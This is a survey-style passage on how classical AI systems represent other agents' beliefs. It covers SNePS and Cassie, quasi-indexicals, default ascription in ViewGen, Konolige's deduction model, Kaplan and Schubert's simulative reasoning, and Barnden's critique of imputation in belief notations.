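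When the user added that John believed Lucy was old, Cassie replied that she understood that John believed "that rich Lucy is old". She had assumed that John's two beliefs were about the same Lucy, and that this Lucy was not the one with the dog. Keeping the two Lucys separate is cautious, since most listeners would probably take John to be talking about the Lucy they had just been discussing, but Cassie has to be told that they are the same. She also doesn't assume that John shares her opinions, whereas a procedure devised by Yorick Wilks and Janusz Bien would do so by default.

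Once someone tells Cassie that the two Lucys are the same, she adds a node that connects them. *Quasi-Indexical Reference in Propositional Semantic Networks* (Rapaport and Shapiro, 1984) let each connected node inherit all the other's properties. Two years later, Rapaport allowed inheritance in one direction only. In his example, Lucy has beliefs about herself. What the system believes about Lucy also holds of the person Lucy has in mind, since they are the same person. But Lucy may be wrong about herself, so the system should not accept everything she believes about herself.

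### De re and de dicto encodings

The network for Oscar's belief is de dicto, because it purports to give Oscar's own way of thinking of Lucy. Rapaport and colleagues also write their networks in an informal notation, in which the two kinds of report are:

- De dicto, "Oscar believes that Lucy is sweet": `Name(B8, 'Oscar') ∧ Believe(B8, Name(B9, 'Lucy')) ∧ Believe(B8, Sweet(B9))`
- De re, "Oscar believes of Lucy that she is sweet": `Name(B8, 'Oscar') ∧ Name(B9, 'Lucy') ∧ Believe(B8, Sweet(B9))`

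The last part is the same in both reports and doesn't specify how Oscar thinks of B9. The difference is that Oscar believes B9's name is "Lucy" in the de dicto report, whereas Cassie believes it in the de re report. A de dicto report is therefore a pair of de re reports about the same node, one for the name and one for the sweetness.

Rapaport and colleagues link the two encodings to where Cassie gets her information. If Oscar tells her what he thinks, she can copy the structure of his belief, including the name he uses. But suppose Oscar believes that a woman he knows as Mitzi is tall, and Cassie knows her as Mary. Boris, who knows both names, tells Cassie that Oscar believes of Mary that she is tall. Cassie stores "Mary" as her own name for the woman, and stores Oscar's belief that this woman is tall. She never hears the name "Mitzi", so she could not predict what Oscar would say if asked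 whether Mary was tall.

The program distinguishes the two cases only by the fixed wordings, "believes that" and "believes of".

### Belief spaces

For Cassie to reason about Oscar's beliefs, she needs to be able to pick them out from everything else in her network. Rapaport and colleagues define the belief spaces as follows:

- The whole network is Cassie's belief space.
- If Cassie believes that Oscar believes or knows a proposition, its node belongs to Cassie's belief space for Oscar. So does every node that can be reached from it by following arcs.
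- If Cassie believes that Oscar believes that Lucy believes a proposition, its node and the nodes below it belong to Cassie's belief space for Oscar's Lucy, and so on for deeper nesting.

In the example, Oscar's belief space contains M49 and M51, together with B9 and the nodes for sweetness and the name. It does not contain M53, because nobody has told Cassie that Oscar has beliefs about his own beliefs.

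Rapaport's 1986 program built nested spaces with a stack, a list in which the latest item goes on top. Given "Bill believes that Stu believes that Hector is philosophical", it put Bill on top of the system itself, and Stu on top of Bill. It then built a node for what the system takes to be Bill's view of Stu's idea of Hector. If the user added that Bill believed that Stu believed that Hector was Guatemalan, the program went back to the same place and reused the nodes for Stu and Hector there.

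### Beliefs about oneself

A de se belief is a belief about oneself as oneself, which the believer would express with "I". Reports of such beliefs contain what the philosopher Hector-Neri Castañeda called quasi-indexicals. Suppose A says to B, "I am going to kill you here now." A witness who overhears this might tell the police that A said to B that he was going to kill him there and then. The witness's "he", "him", "there" and "then" replace A's "I", "you", "here" and "now". Castañeda marked these words with an asterisk, so "he*" means "he himself" as the believer would think of himself.

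Rapaport's main example is John, who has just become editor of the journal *Cognitive Science* but doesn't know it. The post comes with a well-known salary, which the journal pays straight into the new editor's account, so John believes that the editor of *Cognitive Science* is rich. But he has lost heavily on the stock market, and believes that he himself is not rich. These beliefs are consistent because John doesn't know that he is the editor. If a system replaced "the editor of *Cognitive Science*" with "he himself" in the first belief, it would represent John as believing that he himself is rich, which contradicts what he believes.

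A name cannot replace "he himself" either. If John had amnesia, he could believe that he himself was not rich without believing that John was not rich. However, the de re report that John believes *of* himself that he is rich is true, because the person he believes to be rich is in fact him.

The distinction matters for predicting what people will do. Rapaport imagines that Mary is the tallest woman in Muir Woods and that a tree is about to fall on her. If she believes only that a tree is about to fall on the tallest woman in Muir Woods, she will probably stay where she is. She will jump aside if she believes that it is about to fall on *her*.

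### How Cassie came to believe she was rich

Maida and Shapiro's network for "John believes that he is rich" had one node for John, both as the believer and as the person the belief was about. It had no separate proposition giving his name, and Rapaport found that the same network would also serve for "John believes that John is rich". He and Shapiro therefore gave John a second node for the way he thinks of himself. With B2 for John and B3 for John's idea of himself, their encoding was:

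`Name(B2, 'John') ∧ Believe(B2, Ego(B3)) ∧ Believe(B2, Rich(B3))`

`Ego(B3)` stands for the proposition that John would express, roughly, as "B3 is me".

This encoding worked for beliefs but failed for knowledge. A system needs a rule such as "If A knows that P, then P". If a reliable source says that John knows that a road is closed, Cassie should be able to conclude that the road is closed. Castañeda noticed in 1966 that this rule fails when P contains a quasi-indexical. We cannot conclude "he himself is rich" from "John knows that he himself is rich", because the clause on its own doesn't specify who "he himself" is.

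Rapaport and colleagues show what happened when they gave Cassie the rule and told her "You are poor", followed by "John knows that he is rich." The program reasoned in two steps:

1. John knows `Ego(B3)`, so `Ego(B3)` is true. As John's belief, this had meant that B3 was John. As a belief of Cassie's own, it meant that B3 was Cassie.
2. John knows `Rich(B3)`, so `Rich(B3)` is true.

Cassie then announced "I understand that I am rich", although the user had just told her that she was poor. The word "me" hidden in `Ego` had caused no error while the example was only about belief, because Cassie never had to assert what was inside John's belief space. The rule for knowledge took the proposition out of that space, where "me" referred to Cassie instead of John.

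A special rule for quasi-indexicals could have let Cassie infer that John was rich, but the general rule would still have applied to the same nodes and also produced the wrong conclusion.

### The repair

In 1997 Rapaport and colleagues removed `Ego` and used a single node for John, as Maida and Shapiro had done:

`Name(B2, 'John') ∧ Know(B2, Rich(B2))`

The ordinary rule now gives `Rich(B2)`. In a repeat of the conversation with the new encoding, Cassie concluded "John is rich" and drew no conclusion about her own wealth.

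Rapaport and Shapiro had rejected this structure in 1984 because it seemed ambiguous. By 1997 they thought that the ambiguity had come from treating a node as if it were a name. B2 stands for John himself as an object of Cassie's thought, and his name is a separate proposition, which in this formula is outside his belief. "John believes that John is rich" therefore needs a further node for whoever John thinks is called John:

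`Name(B2, 'John') ∧ Believe(B2, Name(B4, 'John')) ∧ Believe(B2, Rich(B4))`

With amnesia, John could have this belief without believing that he himself was rich.

Cassie still needs some way to think about herself, so the authors added an "I"-pointer, which picks out one node as hers at the start of a conversation. The pointer is in the program, not the network, so there is no proposition "B1 is me" for the knowledge rule to copy from one mind to another. *Metacognition in SNePS* (Shapiro, Rapaport and colleagues, 2006) describes a later version of Cassie that kept this arrangement, with registers that hold the terms for "I", "you" and "now". After finding someone called Bill, Cassie says "I found Bill" to other people, but "I found you" to Bill. The term for Cassie is otherwise just like the terms for other agents.

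With this repair, using John's node twice means that he is thinking of himself as himself, so Cassie must avoid this structure when she hears only a de re report. If Boris tells her that Oscar believes of Oscar that he is rich, she must build a new node, B10, for the person Oscar has in mind, and add her own belief that B10 is the same person as B8, her node for Oscar. If Boris then says that Oscar believes that he himself is rich, she adds that belief about B8. She still keeps B10, since Oscar may think that two people are rich.

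The case of the unknowing editor can be represented in the same way. Cassie can have one node for John and another for the editor John has in mind, and believe that they are the same person without attributing that belief to John. The printed conversations test only one sentence about one person's wealth, and Rapaport and colleagues said the simple encoding was enough "at least until more complex data are unearthed".

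### Objections from Wilks, Ballim and Dietrich

Yorick Wilks, Afzal Ballim and Eric Dietrich criticised the earlier theory in 1989. Rapaport and colleagues, whom they were criticising, replied in the 1997 paper and described the objections there in their own words.

The critics held that quasi-indexicals such as "he himself" raise problems of English usage, not of representation. In their view, English speakers need these expressions to report beliefs, but a system's internal language need not have anything that corresponds to them. Rapaport and colleagues agreed that the difficulty arises in interpreting and producing sentences, and they no longer needed a special node such as the one for John's idea of himself. But they insisted that the network must somehow represent what the quasi-indexical contributes to the meaning. They compared Bertrand Russell's analysis of "the", in which "the F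 is G" becomes "one and only one thing is F, and it is G". This analysis preserves what "the" contributes without using the word. They added that some languages, such as Tuburi, have separate pronouns for this purpose, so the problem looks smaller in English than it is.

The critics were partly right. They had also said that a system's representation of an agent should be neutral about the agent's name and other properties, and Rapaport and colleagues cite this advice with approval when they explain their repair. Rapaport and colleagues' reply about meaning is still convincing, because a network that could not distinguish John's belief about himself from his belief about the editor would lack a distinction that affects what John does.

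Wilks and his co-authors also objected that a SNePS network cannot be partitioned into separate belief spaces, the way Gary Hendrix had partitioned other networks in 1979. Rapaport and colleagues replied that this is easy to do by building a node with an arc to each member of the space and letting that node stand for the partition. They also pointed to their formal definition of belief spaces.

Neither answer keeps each agent's beliefs completely separate, because the same node can belong to several belief spaces at once. If Cassie and Oscar agree about Lucy, M51 is both her belief and his. Rapaport and colleagues were modelling only Cassie's mind, so they considered it "a feature-not a bug" that her representation of Oscar's beliefs was thoroughly entangled with her own.

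### The limit the designers accepted

Every node in Cassie's version of Oscar's belief space belongs to Cassie. Oscar has his own network, and a node in hers has no necessary connection with any node in his, even if the two look identical. Her version of a de dicto belief can therefore match the believer's only in structure. Rapaport and colleagues say that it is "exactly" like the believer's, and they put the word in quotation marks.

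Rapaport wrote in 1986 that the system can never represent John's belief exactly, because it can only use its own concepts, and that humans have the same limitation. Chalupsky and Shapiro went further, arguing that because Cassie can think only in her own language of thought, she can understand other agents' beliefs only in her own terms and so unavoidably imputes her own view to them. Barnden had already criticised Maida and Shapiro's networks for attributing the describer's notions to the believer.

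In the network for "Oscar believes that Lucy is sweet", the node for sweetness is Cassie's own concept of sweetness. Cassie assumes that Oscar means the same thing by "sweet", though nothing in his words guarantees it. Rapaport and Shapiro noticed this assumption in a similar example and thought it reasonable because every node is in the system's belief space anyway. They wrote that if the system had reason to believe that the other agent's concept was different, it could and would have to represent the difference.

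That reply allows Cassie to build a second node for whatever Oscar means by "sweet", just as she built a second node for John's Lucy. The new node would still be hers, but it would not have to represent her usual concept of sweetness. Rapaport and Shapiro gave no example of such a node, and did not say how Cassie would discover that she needed one or what she could infer from it. In *What Did You Mean by That?* (2003), Rapaport addressed the related question of how speakers who misunderstand each other can negotiate what they mean.

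## Using one's own beliefs and reasoning to work out another's

Cassie does not assume that John shares her opinions. This prevents some mistakes about him but leaves large gaps in her view of him, because people rarely mention what they take for granted. AI researchers have developed two main ways to fill such gaps. In default ascription, a system assumes that others share its own beliefs unless it has evidence that they don't. In simulative reasoning, the system works out what it would itself conclude from the beliefs it already attributes to someone.

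### Default ascription

Wilks and Bien (1983), in *Beliefs, Points of View, and Multiple Environments*, designed a system that could take part in a conversation about a man called Frank. The user says that Frank is coming tomorrow, and the system replies that perhaps it should leave. When the user asks whether Frank dislikes it, the system answers that it doesn't know, but that the user thinks he does. To reply this way, the system must keep its own view of Frank separate from the user's.

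The system does not store the user's view of Frank in advance. It has one collection of beliefs, or environment, for Frank and another for the user, and combines them when it needs to. In the example, the system thinks that Frank dislikes the user but believes that the user likes him. It takes the user to believe that Frank likes the user and dislikes the system. It also thinks that the user is an alcoholic. To work out the user's view of Frank, it pushes the environment for Frank down into the one for the user:

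1. It starts with a copy of its own view of Frank.
2. It adds the user's beliefs that mention Frank. "Frank dislikes the system" conflicts with nothing in the copy, so it goes in.
3. "Frank likes the user" contradicts "Frank dislikes the user" and replaces it, because the system has evidence that the user sees the matter differently.
4. The rest of the copy stays. The system therefore takes the user to think that Frank believes the user likes him, although it has no direct evidence of this.

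The system does not use its opinion that the user is an alcoholic, because the user does not hold that belief. The system then pushes its environment for itself into the result, which gives the user's view of Frank's view of the system. In this view, Frank dislikes the system, and since Frank is coming, the system infers that it should leave.

Wilks and Bien also proposed that a belief that enters an environment without contradicting anything should stay there. They called this percolation. After the conversation, "Frank dislikes the system" would become one of the system's own beliefs, with no record that it was only the user's opinion. They argued that this saves effort and could explain how people come to hold beliefs without evidence, but it would also make the system easy to mislead.

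In *Belief Ascription, Metaphor, and Intensional Identification*, Ballim, Wilks and Barnden (1991) ask readers whether they already know what Gorbachev believes the US President believes about Colonel Qaddafi. Most people could work out an answer but are unlikely to have one ready. The paper describes ViewGen, a program that builds other people's viewpoints on demand in much the same way.

In one example, ViewGen acts as a medical diagnostician. It believes that John is six feet tall and not healthy, and it knows that John thinks he is healthy. When it constructs John's view of himself, it copies its own belief about his height, but John's opinion that he is healthy blocks its belief that he is not. Blocking requires some general knowledge, such as that nobody is both sick and healthy, or has eyes that are both green and blue.

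Specialist knowledge needs the opposite default. A man who knows how many fillings he has should not assume that his neighbour knows too, though his dentist may know. Ballim and colleagues call such beliefs "atypical", and include expertise, self-knowledge and secrets among them. ViewGen represents them with lambda expressions, which it uses as descriptions that only a qualified believer can evaluate. Anyone can believe that the right drug for a disease is whichever drug treats it, but only a doctor or a well-informed patient can work out which drug that is. The program therefore needs a record of which of its beliefs are specialised and who is qualified to hold them. If a specialised belief is unmarked, the program will attribute it to everyone, much as people tend to overestimate how much others know.

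### John and the editorship

Rapaport applied Wilks and Bien's procedure to his example of John, the unknowing editor of *Cognitive Science*, who believes that the editor is rich but that he himself is not. The system believes that John is the editor and that he is rich. To work out John's view of himself, it pushes its environment for John into itself. By Rapaport's reconstruction, the system then attributes four beliefs to John:

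1. He is not rich.
2. The editor of *Cognitive Science* is rich.
3. He is the editor of *Cognitive Science*.
4. He is rich.

John holds only beliefs 1 and 2. The system has copied the other two from its own view of him, and belief 4 contradicts belief 1.

Rapaport was not certain he had followed the procedure correctly, and he considered two other readings on which belief 4 drops out. These seem closer to Wilks and Bien's rule, since the system has explicit evidence that John doesn't think he is rich. But the three remaining beliefs still cannot all be true, because if John is the editor and the editor is rich, then John is rich.

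No two of these three beliefs contradict each other, so a program that only compares beliefs in pairs will miss the problem. Ballim and colleagues recognise that a system often has to check larger combinations too, which could stop ViewGen from attributing belief 3 to John. But this would not help if John had no opinion about his own wealth. Nothing would then contradict beliefs 3 and 4, so the program would represent John as knowing about his secret appointment unless someone had marked it as a secret.

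Rapaport traced the problem to the procedure's use of one symbol for both John as the system thinks of him and John as he thinks of himself. Ballim and colleagues respond in a footnote to a similar case of his, in which a man with amnesia has beliefs about someone who is in fact himself. They say that ViewGen can handle it by using two environments for John within John's viewpoint. The same method would separate John's idea of himself from his idea of the editor.

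This answers the objection that ViewGen cannot represent John's beliefs, but leaves a problem with the default rule. ViewGen attributes all its own beliefs to John by default, so it separates the two ideas only if it has evidence that John doesn't know he is the editor.

### Simulative reasoning

A system also needs to work out what people infer from their beliefs. Kaplan and Schubert's *A computational model of belief* (2000) gives the example of an observer who knows that Mary sees dark clouds and hears thunder. The observer concludes that she thinks it will rain soon, because that is what he would think in her position.

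Maida (1986), in *Introspection and Reasoning about the Beliefs of other Agents*, credits the term "simulative reasoning" to Lewis Creary and explains how a system could acquire the ability. The system needs a description of its own reasoning, such as "if I believe P, and I believe that P implies Q, then I believe Q". To reason about another agent, Pat, it can copy this description and replace each reference to itself with "Pat", a process Maida calls projective analogy. The system can attribute to Pat only the reasoning it has a description of in itself. In Maida's example, the system uses projective analogy but has no description of doing so, so it cannot attribute this ability to Pat.

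### Konolige's deduction model

In Konolige's deduction model, each agent has a finite or infinite set of base beliefs and its own rules of inference. The agent believes every sentence that it can derive from the base beliefs using those rules. To find out what Mike believes, a system runs Mike's rules on Mike's base beliefs.

Suppose Mike believes that if it is raining, the match is off, and that the match is on. Someone with the rule "from 'if P then Q' and 'not Q', infer 'not P'" will conclude that it is not raining. If Mike lacks this rule and has no other way to reach the conclusion, he will not believe it, even though it follows from his beliefs. A system that has the rule itself can still represent Mike correctly by leaving it out of the set of rules it attributes to him, so the model does not treat him as logically omniscient.

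Konolige required each rule to have a fixed, finite number of premises and a conclusion that an algorithm can compute from them. Kaplan and Schubert explain that he seems to have wanted to exclude default rules, which depend on the agent's whole set of beliefs, including whether a particular belief is missing from it. They also point out that an agent in this model can learn only by adding to its base beliefs. If it learns something that contradicts an earlier belief, it then believes both.

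The deduction model also needs base beliefs to reason from. Konolige had a notation for nested views, such as John's view of Sue's view of Kim's beliefs, but Ballim and colleagues complain that he gave no method for working out what they contain. Default ascription could supply the base beliefs, and the deduction model could then derive their consequences.

### When simulation is sound

In Kaplan and Schubert's model, each agent has a "belief machine" with two functions. TELL gives the machine a sentence, which may change its state. ASK checks whether the machine currently accepts a sentence, and always returns yes or no in a finite time. The agent believes every sentence for which ASK returns yes. The machine covers only effortless inferences, such as that Copenhagen is north of Rome, which most people would say they had always known. It doesn't cover inferences that take work, such as whether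 97 is prime.

Simulation then follows a simple rule. If Mary believes certain premises, and a new machine that has received only those premises says yes to a conclusion, infer that Mary believes the conclusion. Kaplan and Schubert assume that everyone has the same machine, so people's beliefs differ only because they have learned different things. They prove that the rule never leads to a false conclusion if the machine meets three conditions:

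- **Closure:** Telling the machine something it already believes does not change what it believes.
- **Finite basis:** Any set of beliefs that the machine can have is one that a new machine could reach by accepting a finite list of sentences, without giving up any beliefs on the way.
- **Commutativity:** If the machine can accept a list of sentences without giving up any beliefs, it can do so in any order and will end up with the same beliefs.

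The proof takes four steps:

1. By the finite basis condition, some list of sentences would give a new machine exactly Mary's beliefs.
2. Mary already believes the premises. By closure, adding them to the end of this list changes nothing.
3. By commutativity, the machine would end up with the same beliefs if it received the premises first and the list afterwards.
4. A machine that has received only the premises believes the conclusion. It gives up no beliefs as it goes through the list, so it still believes the conclusion at the end, when its beliefs are exactly Mary's.

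The conditions allow some changes of belief. Kaplan and Schubert describe a machine that meets all three and discards old beliefs when it receives a sentence that contradicts them.

A reasoner who stops after a fixed number of steps violates closure. Suppose Mary can take only one step from what she has learned. She has learned that it is Monday, that the museum is shut if it is Monday, and that the museum café is shut if the museum is. She infers that the museum is shut, but inferring that the café is shut would take a second step, so she has no belief about the café. An observer who knows only that she believes the museum is shut, and that she believes the café is shut if the museum is, will simulate one step from those beliefs and wrongly conclude that she believes the café is shut. The observer has missed that Mary already used her one step to infer that the museum is shut.

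Haas's version of simulation does not need closure, but it requires the observer to know that the believer has started trying to settle the question.

Kaplan and Schubert also give an example that violates the finite basis condition. Their machine answers yes to any sentence it has received, and it can also report what it does not believe. Suppose an observer knows only that Ann believes the shop is open. If the machine receives only the sentence "The shop is open", it will output "I do not believe that it is raining". The observer will conclude that Ann believes she does not believe it is raining, but Ann may have heard that it is. Under the finite basis condition, whatever a new machine believes must remain among its beliefs in every later state. This machine violates the condition because it believes "I do not believe that it is raining" when it is new, but no longer does once it receives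 the sentence "It is raining".

Default reasoning causes similar trouble. If Ann hears that Tweety is a bird, she may assume that Tweety can fly, then drop the assumption when she learns that Tweety is a penguin. An observer who doesn't know that she has learned this will wrongly conclude that she believes Tweety can fly. Kaplan and Schubert show that a machine that reasons this way cannot meet both the finite basis and commutativity conditions, though Kaplan developed another form of simulation for such machines.

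ViewGen's default ascription is a form of default reasoning, because the program assumes that others agree with it until it learns otherwise. If Ann's machine works out Bob's beliefs in the same way, Kaplan and Schubert's proof does not apply to an observer who simulates Ann's reasoning to work out what she thinks Bob believes.

### How alike the representer and believer must be

| | Beliefs | Rules of inference | Concepts |
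|---|---|---|---|
| Default ascription | Alike, except for specialist knowledge or where there is contrary evidence | Alike by default | The believer has the concepts used in the beliefs that the system copies |
| Deduction model | May differ | May differ, but the system must know the believer's rules | The system's language can express the believer's beliefs |
| Kaplan and Schubert's simulation | May differ | The same belief machine | The same sentence means the same to both |

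Having the same belief machine is a strong requirement. Identically built artificial agents meet it, and Kaplan and Schubert consider it a reasonable first approximation for people. For reasoners that are only similar, Kaplan and Schubert recommend treating a simulation's result as a default conclusion that later evidence can overturn.

The deduction model avoids this requirement, but the system then has to find out which rules the believer uses. Ballim and colleagues argue that no finite amount of conversation could prove that someone reasons from "P" and "if P then Q" to "Q". They therefore treat shared reasoning as another default assumption. Alechina and Logan (2010), in *Belief ascription under bounded resources*, studied agents that attribute both beliefs and rules to one another. They showed that agents with limited memory and computing power are not guaranteed to attribute beliefs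 correctly, even in the limit, and proposed a way around the problem for realistic agents.

Differences in concepts are harder to allow for. Kaplan and Schubert let a machine store information in any form, including maps and diagrams, but require all its inputs and outputs to be sentences of one shared language. Konolige suggested a way to model reasoners who stop after a few steps. Kaplan and Schubert object that it would give the believer's sentences a different interpretation from the observer's. In that case, they ask, "how are we to understand what beliefs we are attributing?"

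Ballim and colleagues allow more for differences in meaning, because they treat beliefs about what words mean like any other beliefs. In their example, John believes that thalassemia, a blood disease, is a province of Greece. ViewGen can record this as John's mistaken belief and use it to avoid ascribing its own beliefs about the disease to him. But it describes his mistake with its own concepts of a province and of Greece, and assumes that he has these concepts too.

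## When the describer's notions are attributed to the believer

ViewGen describes John's mistake about thalassemia with its own concepts, which does no harm because John almost certainly has them too. But a program may also describe a belief with notions that the believer lacks or isn't using, and then draw false conclusions about what the believer will do. Barnden examined this problem in *Imputations and Explications*. In his terms, an explication represents one notion using others, as when a program with no symbol for "bachelor" stores "unmarried man". An imputation attributes to a believer notions that come from the representer's own way of describing things. He argues that an explication can be harmless until a program uses it inside a belief report, where it may become an imputation.

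### Boiling water

Suppose a program has no symbol for boiling, and represents "The water is boiling" as the claim that the water is forcibly expelling water vapour. With `w` for the water, the formula is:

`∃v (vapour(v) ∧ expel(w, v))`

This is adequate as long as the program reasons only about water. When someone tells it that Mike believes the water is boiling, it puts a belief operator in front:

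`B(mike, ∃v (vapour(v) ∧ expel(w, v)))`

But the program would use the same formula for "Mike believes that the water is forcibly expelling some water vapour", which the formula fits better. Mike can believe that the water is boiling without thinking about vapour, and the program cannot record this.

In Barnden's example, Mike did badly in physics at school and feels anxious whenever he thinks about water vapour. A program that knows this will conclude that Mike is anxious, even though he has noticed only that the water is boiling.

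The mistake is a case of opacity. In the Morning Star and Evening Star example, the error came from replacing one name with another, whereas here the program replaces a whole clause with one that follows from it, given the facts about boiling. The definition itself may be correct.

A more everyday definition makes such errors rarer. Suppose the program represents boiling as bubbling, being very hot and giving off a white mist. Most people who see water boiling would agree that it is doing all three. But suppose the program also has a rule that anyone who believes there is mist in a room with a painting will remove the painting. Given that there is a valuable painting in the room and that Mike believes the water is boiling, the program will predict that he will remove the painting, but he may be too preoccupied to have thought about the mist.

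Barnden compares the program's step to a plausible inference, which is usually right but must be withdrawn if it proves wrong. This program can't withdraw the step, because it can record a belief about boiling only as a belief about bubbling, heat and mist.

A program with a symbol for boiling could store `B(mike, boiling(w))` instead. This formula leaves open how Mike thinks of boiling. He may have a complex concept that includes bubbling and mist, or just the word "boiling" in his inner speech. The longer formula commits the program to one answer without any evidence about Mike.

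### Definitions of belief

A designer can add an undefined symbol for boiling whenever a program needs one. Belief is harder to leave undefined, because many theories of belief explain what believing consists in. When the notation represents one person's belief about another's belief, it may attribute the theory's explanation to the first person.

In the quotational notation, Mike's belief that Mary is clever is a relation between Mike and the formula `clever(mary)`. This may describe Mike well, but `B(george, 'B(mike, 'clever(mary)')')` represents George as having a belief about a formula. With Barnden's invented verb "believes-quoted-expression", the whole formula is a natural way to write that George believes that Mike believes-quoted-expression "clever(mary)", which is hardly ever true of an ordinary person. The attribution would be correct if George were a robot of Haas's design, which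 assumes that everyone stores sentences in its own language, because imputing a notion is an error only if the believer doesn't use it.

Creary's scheme leads to a stranger attribution. His formula for Mike's belief is `believe(mike, Clever(Mary))`, where `Clever` is a function that takes a concept of a person and returns the proposition that this person is clever. George's belief about it is `believe(george, Believe(Mike, Clever$(Mary$)))`. Barnden's objection takes three steps:

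1. `Clever` in the formula for Mike's belief shows that Mike is thinking about what `clever` stands for, the property of being clever.
2. The next level works in the same way, so `Clever$` in the formula for George's belief shows that George is thinking about what `Clever` stands for.
3. `Clever` stands for a function that builds propositions out of concepts. The formula therefore represents George as thinking about this function, which only a theorist would normally do.

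Step 2 is an assumption that Barnden considers reasonable. But Creary did not fully explain what a concept of a concept is, so a defender of the scheme could try to interpret the dollar sign differently. In *Intensions as Such*, Barnden (1983) had already pointed out a difficulty with these functions and proposed replacing them with a concept-forming function that corresponds roughly to the English phrase "the proposition that".

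The confusion could mislead a program that interprets statements about Creary's theory. Suppose someone tells it, truthfully, that George has no opinion on whether Mike believes "the Clever-concept of the Mary-concept". The program would take this to mean that George has no opinion on whether Mike believes that Mary is clever. But George may have an opinion on that even if he has never heard of Creary's functions.

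Barnden's other target is situation semantics, a theory of what sentences mean that Jon Barwise and John Perry published in 1983. In his simplified version, Mike's belief that Mary is clever relates him to a situation type, "y is clever", together with a link from y to Mary. Barwise and Perry had not applied this analysis to nested beliefs, so Barnden extended it. Under this extension, George believes that Mike has the theory's special relation to a situation type.

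Barnden tests this result with an imaginary conversation. Jill says that George thinks Mike believes that Mary is clever. Jack restates her remark in the language of situation semantics, and Jill objects that George has never come across the theory. If the two remarks had the same meaning, Jill would be contradicting herself, and a correct account of meaning should not imply that she is.

Situation semantics may still be right about what belief is. People may believe something exactly when they have the right relation to a situation type, just as water may boil exactly when it forcibly expels vapour. The mistake is to use the definition inside a report of what someone thinks.

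The operator notation escapes the problem because it leaves belief undefined. In `B(george, B(mike, clever(mary)))`, the inner `B` attributes to George a notion of believing but no theory of it. The problem returns if the designer saves on operators by defining one attitude in terms of another. Suppose the program treats knowledge as justified true belief, with `JB` for "justifiably believes". It then represents "Mike knows that Mary is clever" as `clever(mary) ∧ JB(mike, clever(mary))`, and "George believes that Mike knows that Mary is clever" as:

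`B(george, clever(mary) ∧ JB(mike, clever(mary)))`

This represents George as believing that Mary is clever and that Mike is justified in believing so. Barnden doubts that people ordinarily think about knowledge in terms of justification. A separate, undefined operator for knowledge would avoid attributing the notion of justification to George, but the program would then need an extra rule to infer that Mary is clever from the fact that Mike knows it.

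Barnden rejects designing a notation for simple beliefs first and adding nesting later, because many imputations appear only in nested beliefs. He discusses only conscious beliefs, so his objections leave open whether George's brain unconsciously uses something like quoted formulas or Creary's functions.

### Use inside an agent and use as a theory

How much it matters that the describer's notions are attributed to the believer depends on what the notation is for. A human or artificial agent may use it to deal with the world. A theorist may instead offer it as an objective account of what people believe or what belief reports mean.

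An agent can tolerate an error that rarely does harm. If people who see boiling water nearly always notice the mist, a robot that attributes thoughts of mist to them will usually predict them correctly. The vapour definition is unsuitable even for a robot, because few people think of boiling that way. Creary proposed his scheme only for AI programs, and Barnden accepts that it might be good enough for them, provided nobody talks to the programs about Creary's functions.

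An odd imputation does no harm unless the program has a rule that uses it. The vapour definition leads to a false prediction only when combined with the information about Mike's anxiety. Barnden regards talk of imputations as an intuitive way to say that a program does not use and distinguish sentences as appropriately as it might.

Barnden's objection is more serious for Barwise and Perry than for Creary, because they were offering a theory of meaning, which has to be right even in rare cases. If Mike can believe that water is boiling without thinking about mist, then a theory on which the report of his belief means that he has a belief about mist is false. The theorist has also made a psychological claim about how people think of boiling, perhaps without noticing.

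Barnden gives a similar warning about Roger Schank's 1973 work on language, which analysed all actions into combinations of a few primitive ones. Schank was interested in how agents process language, but a theorist who used his primitives in an objective account of meaning would be attributing them to every believer. Barnden expects more harmful imputations the more primitive the vocabulary is.

In *A Viewpoint Distinction in the Representation of Propositional Attitudes*, Barnden argues that Maida and Shapiro confused describing an agent's concepts with using them. When a node in a robot's own network is part of the robot's concept of Bill, it stands for Bill, but a node in a theorist's description of the robot may stand for that concept. Maida and Shapiro said their nodes stood for concepts, but they also wanted robots to use the networks.

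Their network for "Bill believes that John is taller than Mary" connects a node for the concept of Bill to a node for a proposition. A program that translates the network into English must go from the concept of Bill to the man himself, because he is the one who believes. It must not take the same step with the proposition, because that would lead to a truth value, which is not what Bill believes.

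A rule that the program should never take this step with the object of a belief would fail for "Bill believes Mike's favourite proposition". The object node there stands for a concept of a proposition, but Bill believes the proposition itself, so the program has to take the step. According to Barnden, the problem arises because Maida and Shapiro replaced Bill with a concept of Bill but did not replace the proposition with a concept of the proposition.

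Barnden considers this difficulty distinct from imputation, but he also finds an imputation in the networks. Suppose Mike believes of Jim's mother that she is clever, though he may never have heard of Jim. The network has a node for Mike's idea of the woman, and a link which represents that this idea and the concept "Jim's mother" are of the same person. If George believes that Mike has this belief, the natural network makes the link part of what George believes. The network thus represents George as thinking about two concepts and believing that they refer to the same person. Barnden finds it more plausible that George simply thinks Mike has an idea of a person that describes Jim's mother.

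### Three remedies

One remedy is to use only definitions that ordinary people would use. A program could then represent boiling as bubbling, heat and mist, but not as the expulsion of vapour. Occasional errors are acceptable in a program, but not in a theory of meaning, so this remedy suits only programs. The designer can represent belief itself with the undefined modal operator, but this brings back modal logic's other difficulties, such as its inability to express "Mike believes everything Bill believes" in a single formula. The designer can also avoid definitions, but the program will then need a very large number of symbols.

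Barnden (1988), in *Propositional Attitudes, Commonsense Reasoning and Metaphor*, gives a further reason to use everyday definitions, which is that programs need them to draw useful conclusions. Suppose a program has two facts: a professor believes a colleague's theory is threatened, and she is usually right about whether there is experimental evidence against a theory. If the program represents her as believing that some experiment provides such evidence, it can infer that there probably is one. It could not infer this from an undefined symbol for "threatened".

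For mental states, the everyday definition is often a metaphor. Suppose the professor hopes that her colleague will realise his theory is faulty, but fears that this idea is struggling against his wishful thinking. She is thinking of his mind as a battleground, so the program should represent her as hoping that the idea will win. The program therefore has to work out from the context which metaphor she is using. Barnden was still working on how a program could choose between definitions.

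Another remedy is to keep the technical definition but wrap it up, so that the program does not attribute its parts to Mike. Barnden uses two functions for this, written `$` and `χ`. With more readable names, `Idea(mike, x)` stands for Mike's standard concept of x, and `Join(mike, P, C)` stands for the thought that Mike forms from a concept of a property and a concept of a thing. "Mike believes that the water is boiling" becomes:

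`B(mike, Join(mike, Idea(mike, λu. ∃v (vapour(v) ∧ expel(u, v))), Idea(mike, w)))`

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out:

1. `∃v (vapour(v) ∧ expel(u, v))` is the program's definition of boiling, with `u` in place of the water.
2. `λu.` turns the definition into a name for a property. For the program, this is the property of boiling.
3. `Idea(mike, λu. …)` stands for Mike's concept of that property. The program's description of the property is complex, but Mike's concept of it may be simple.
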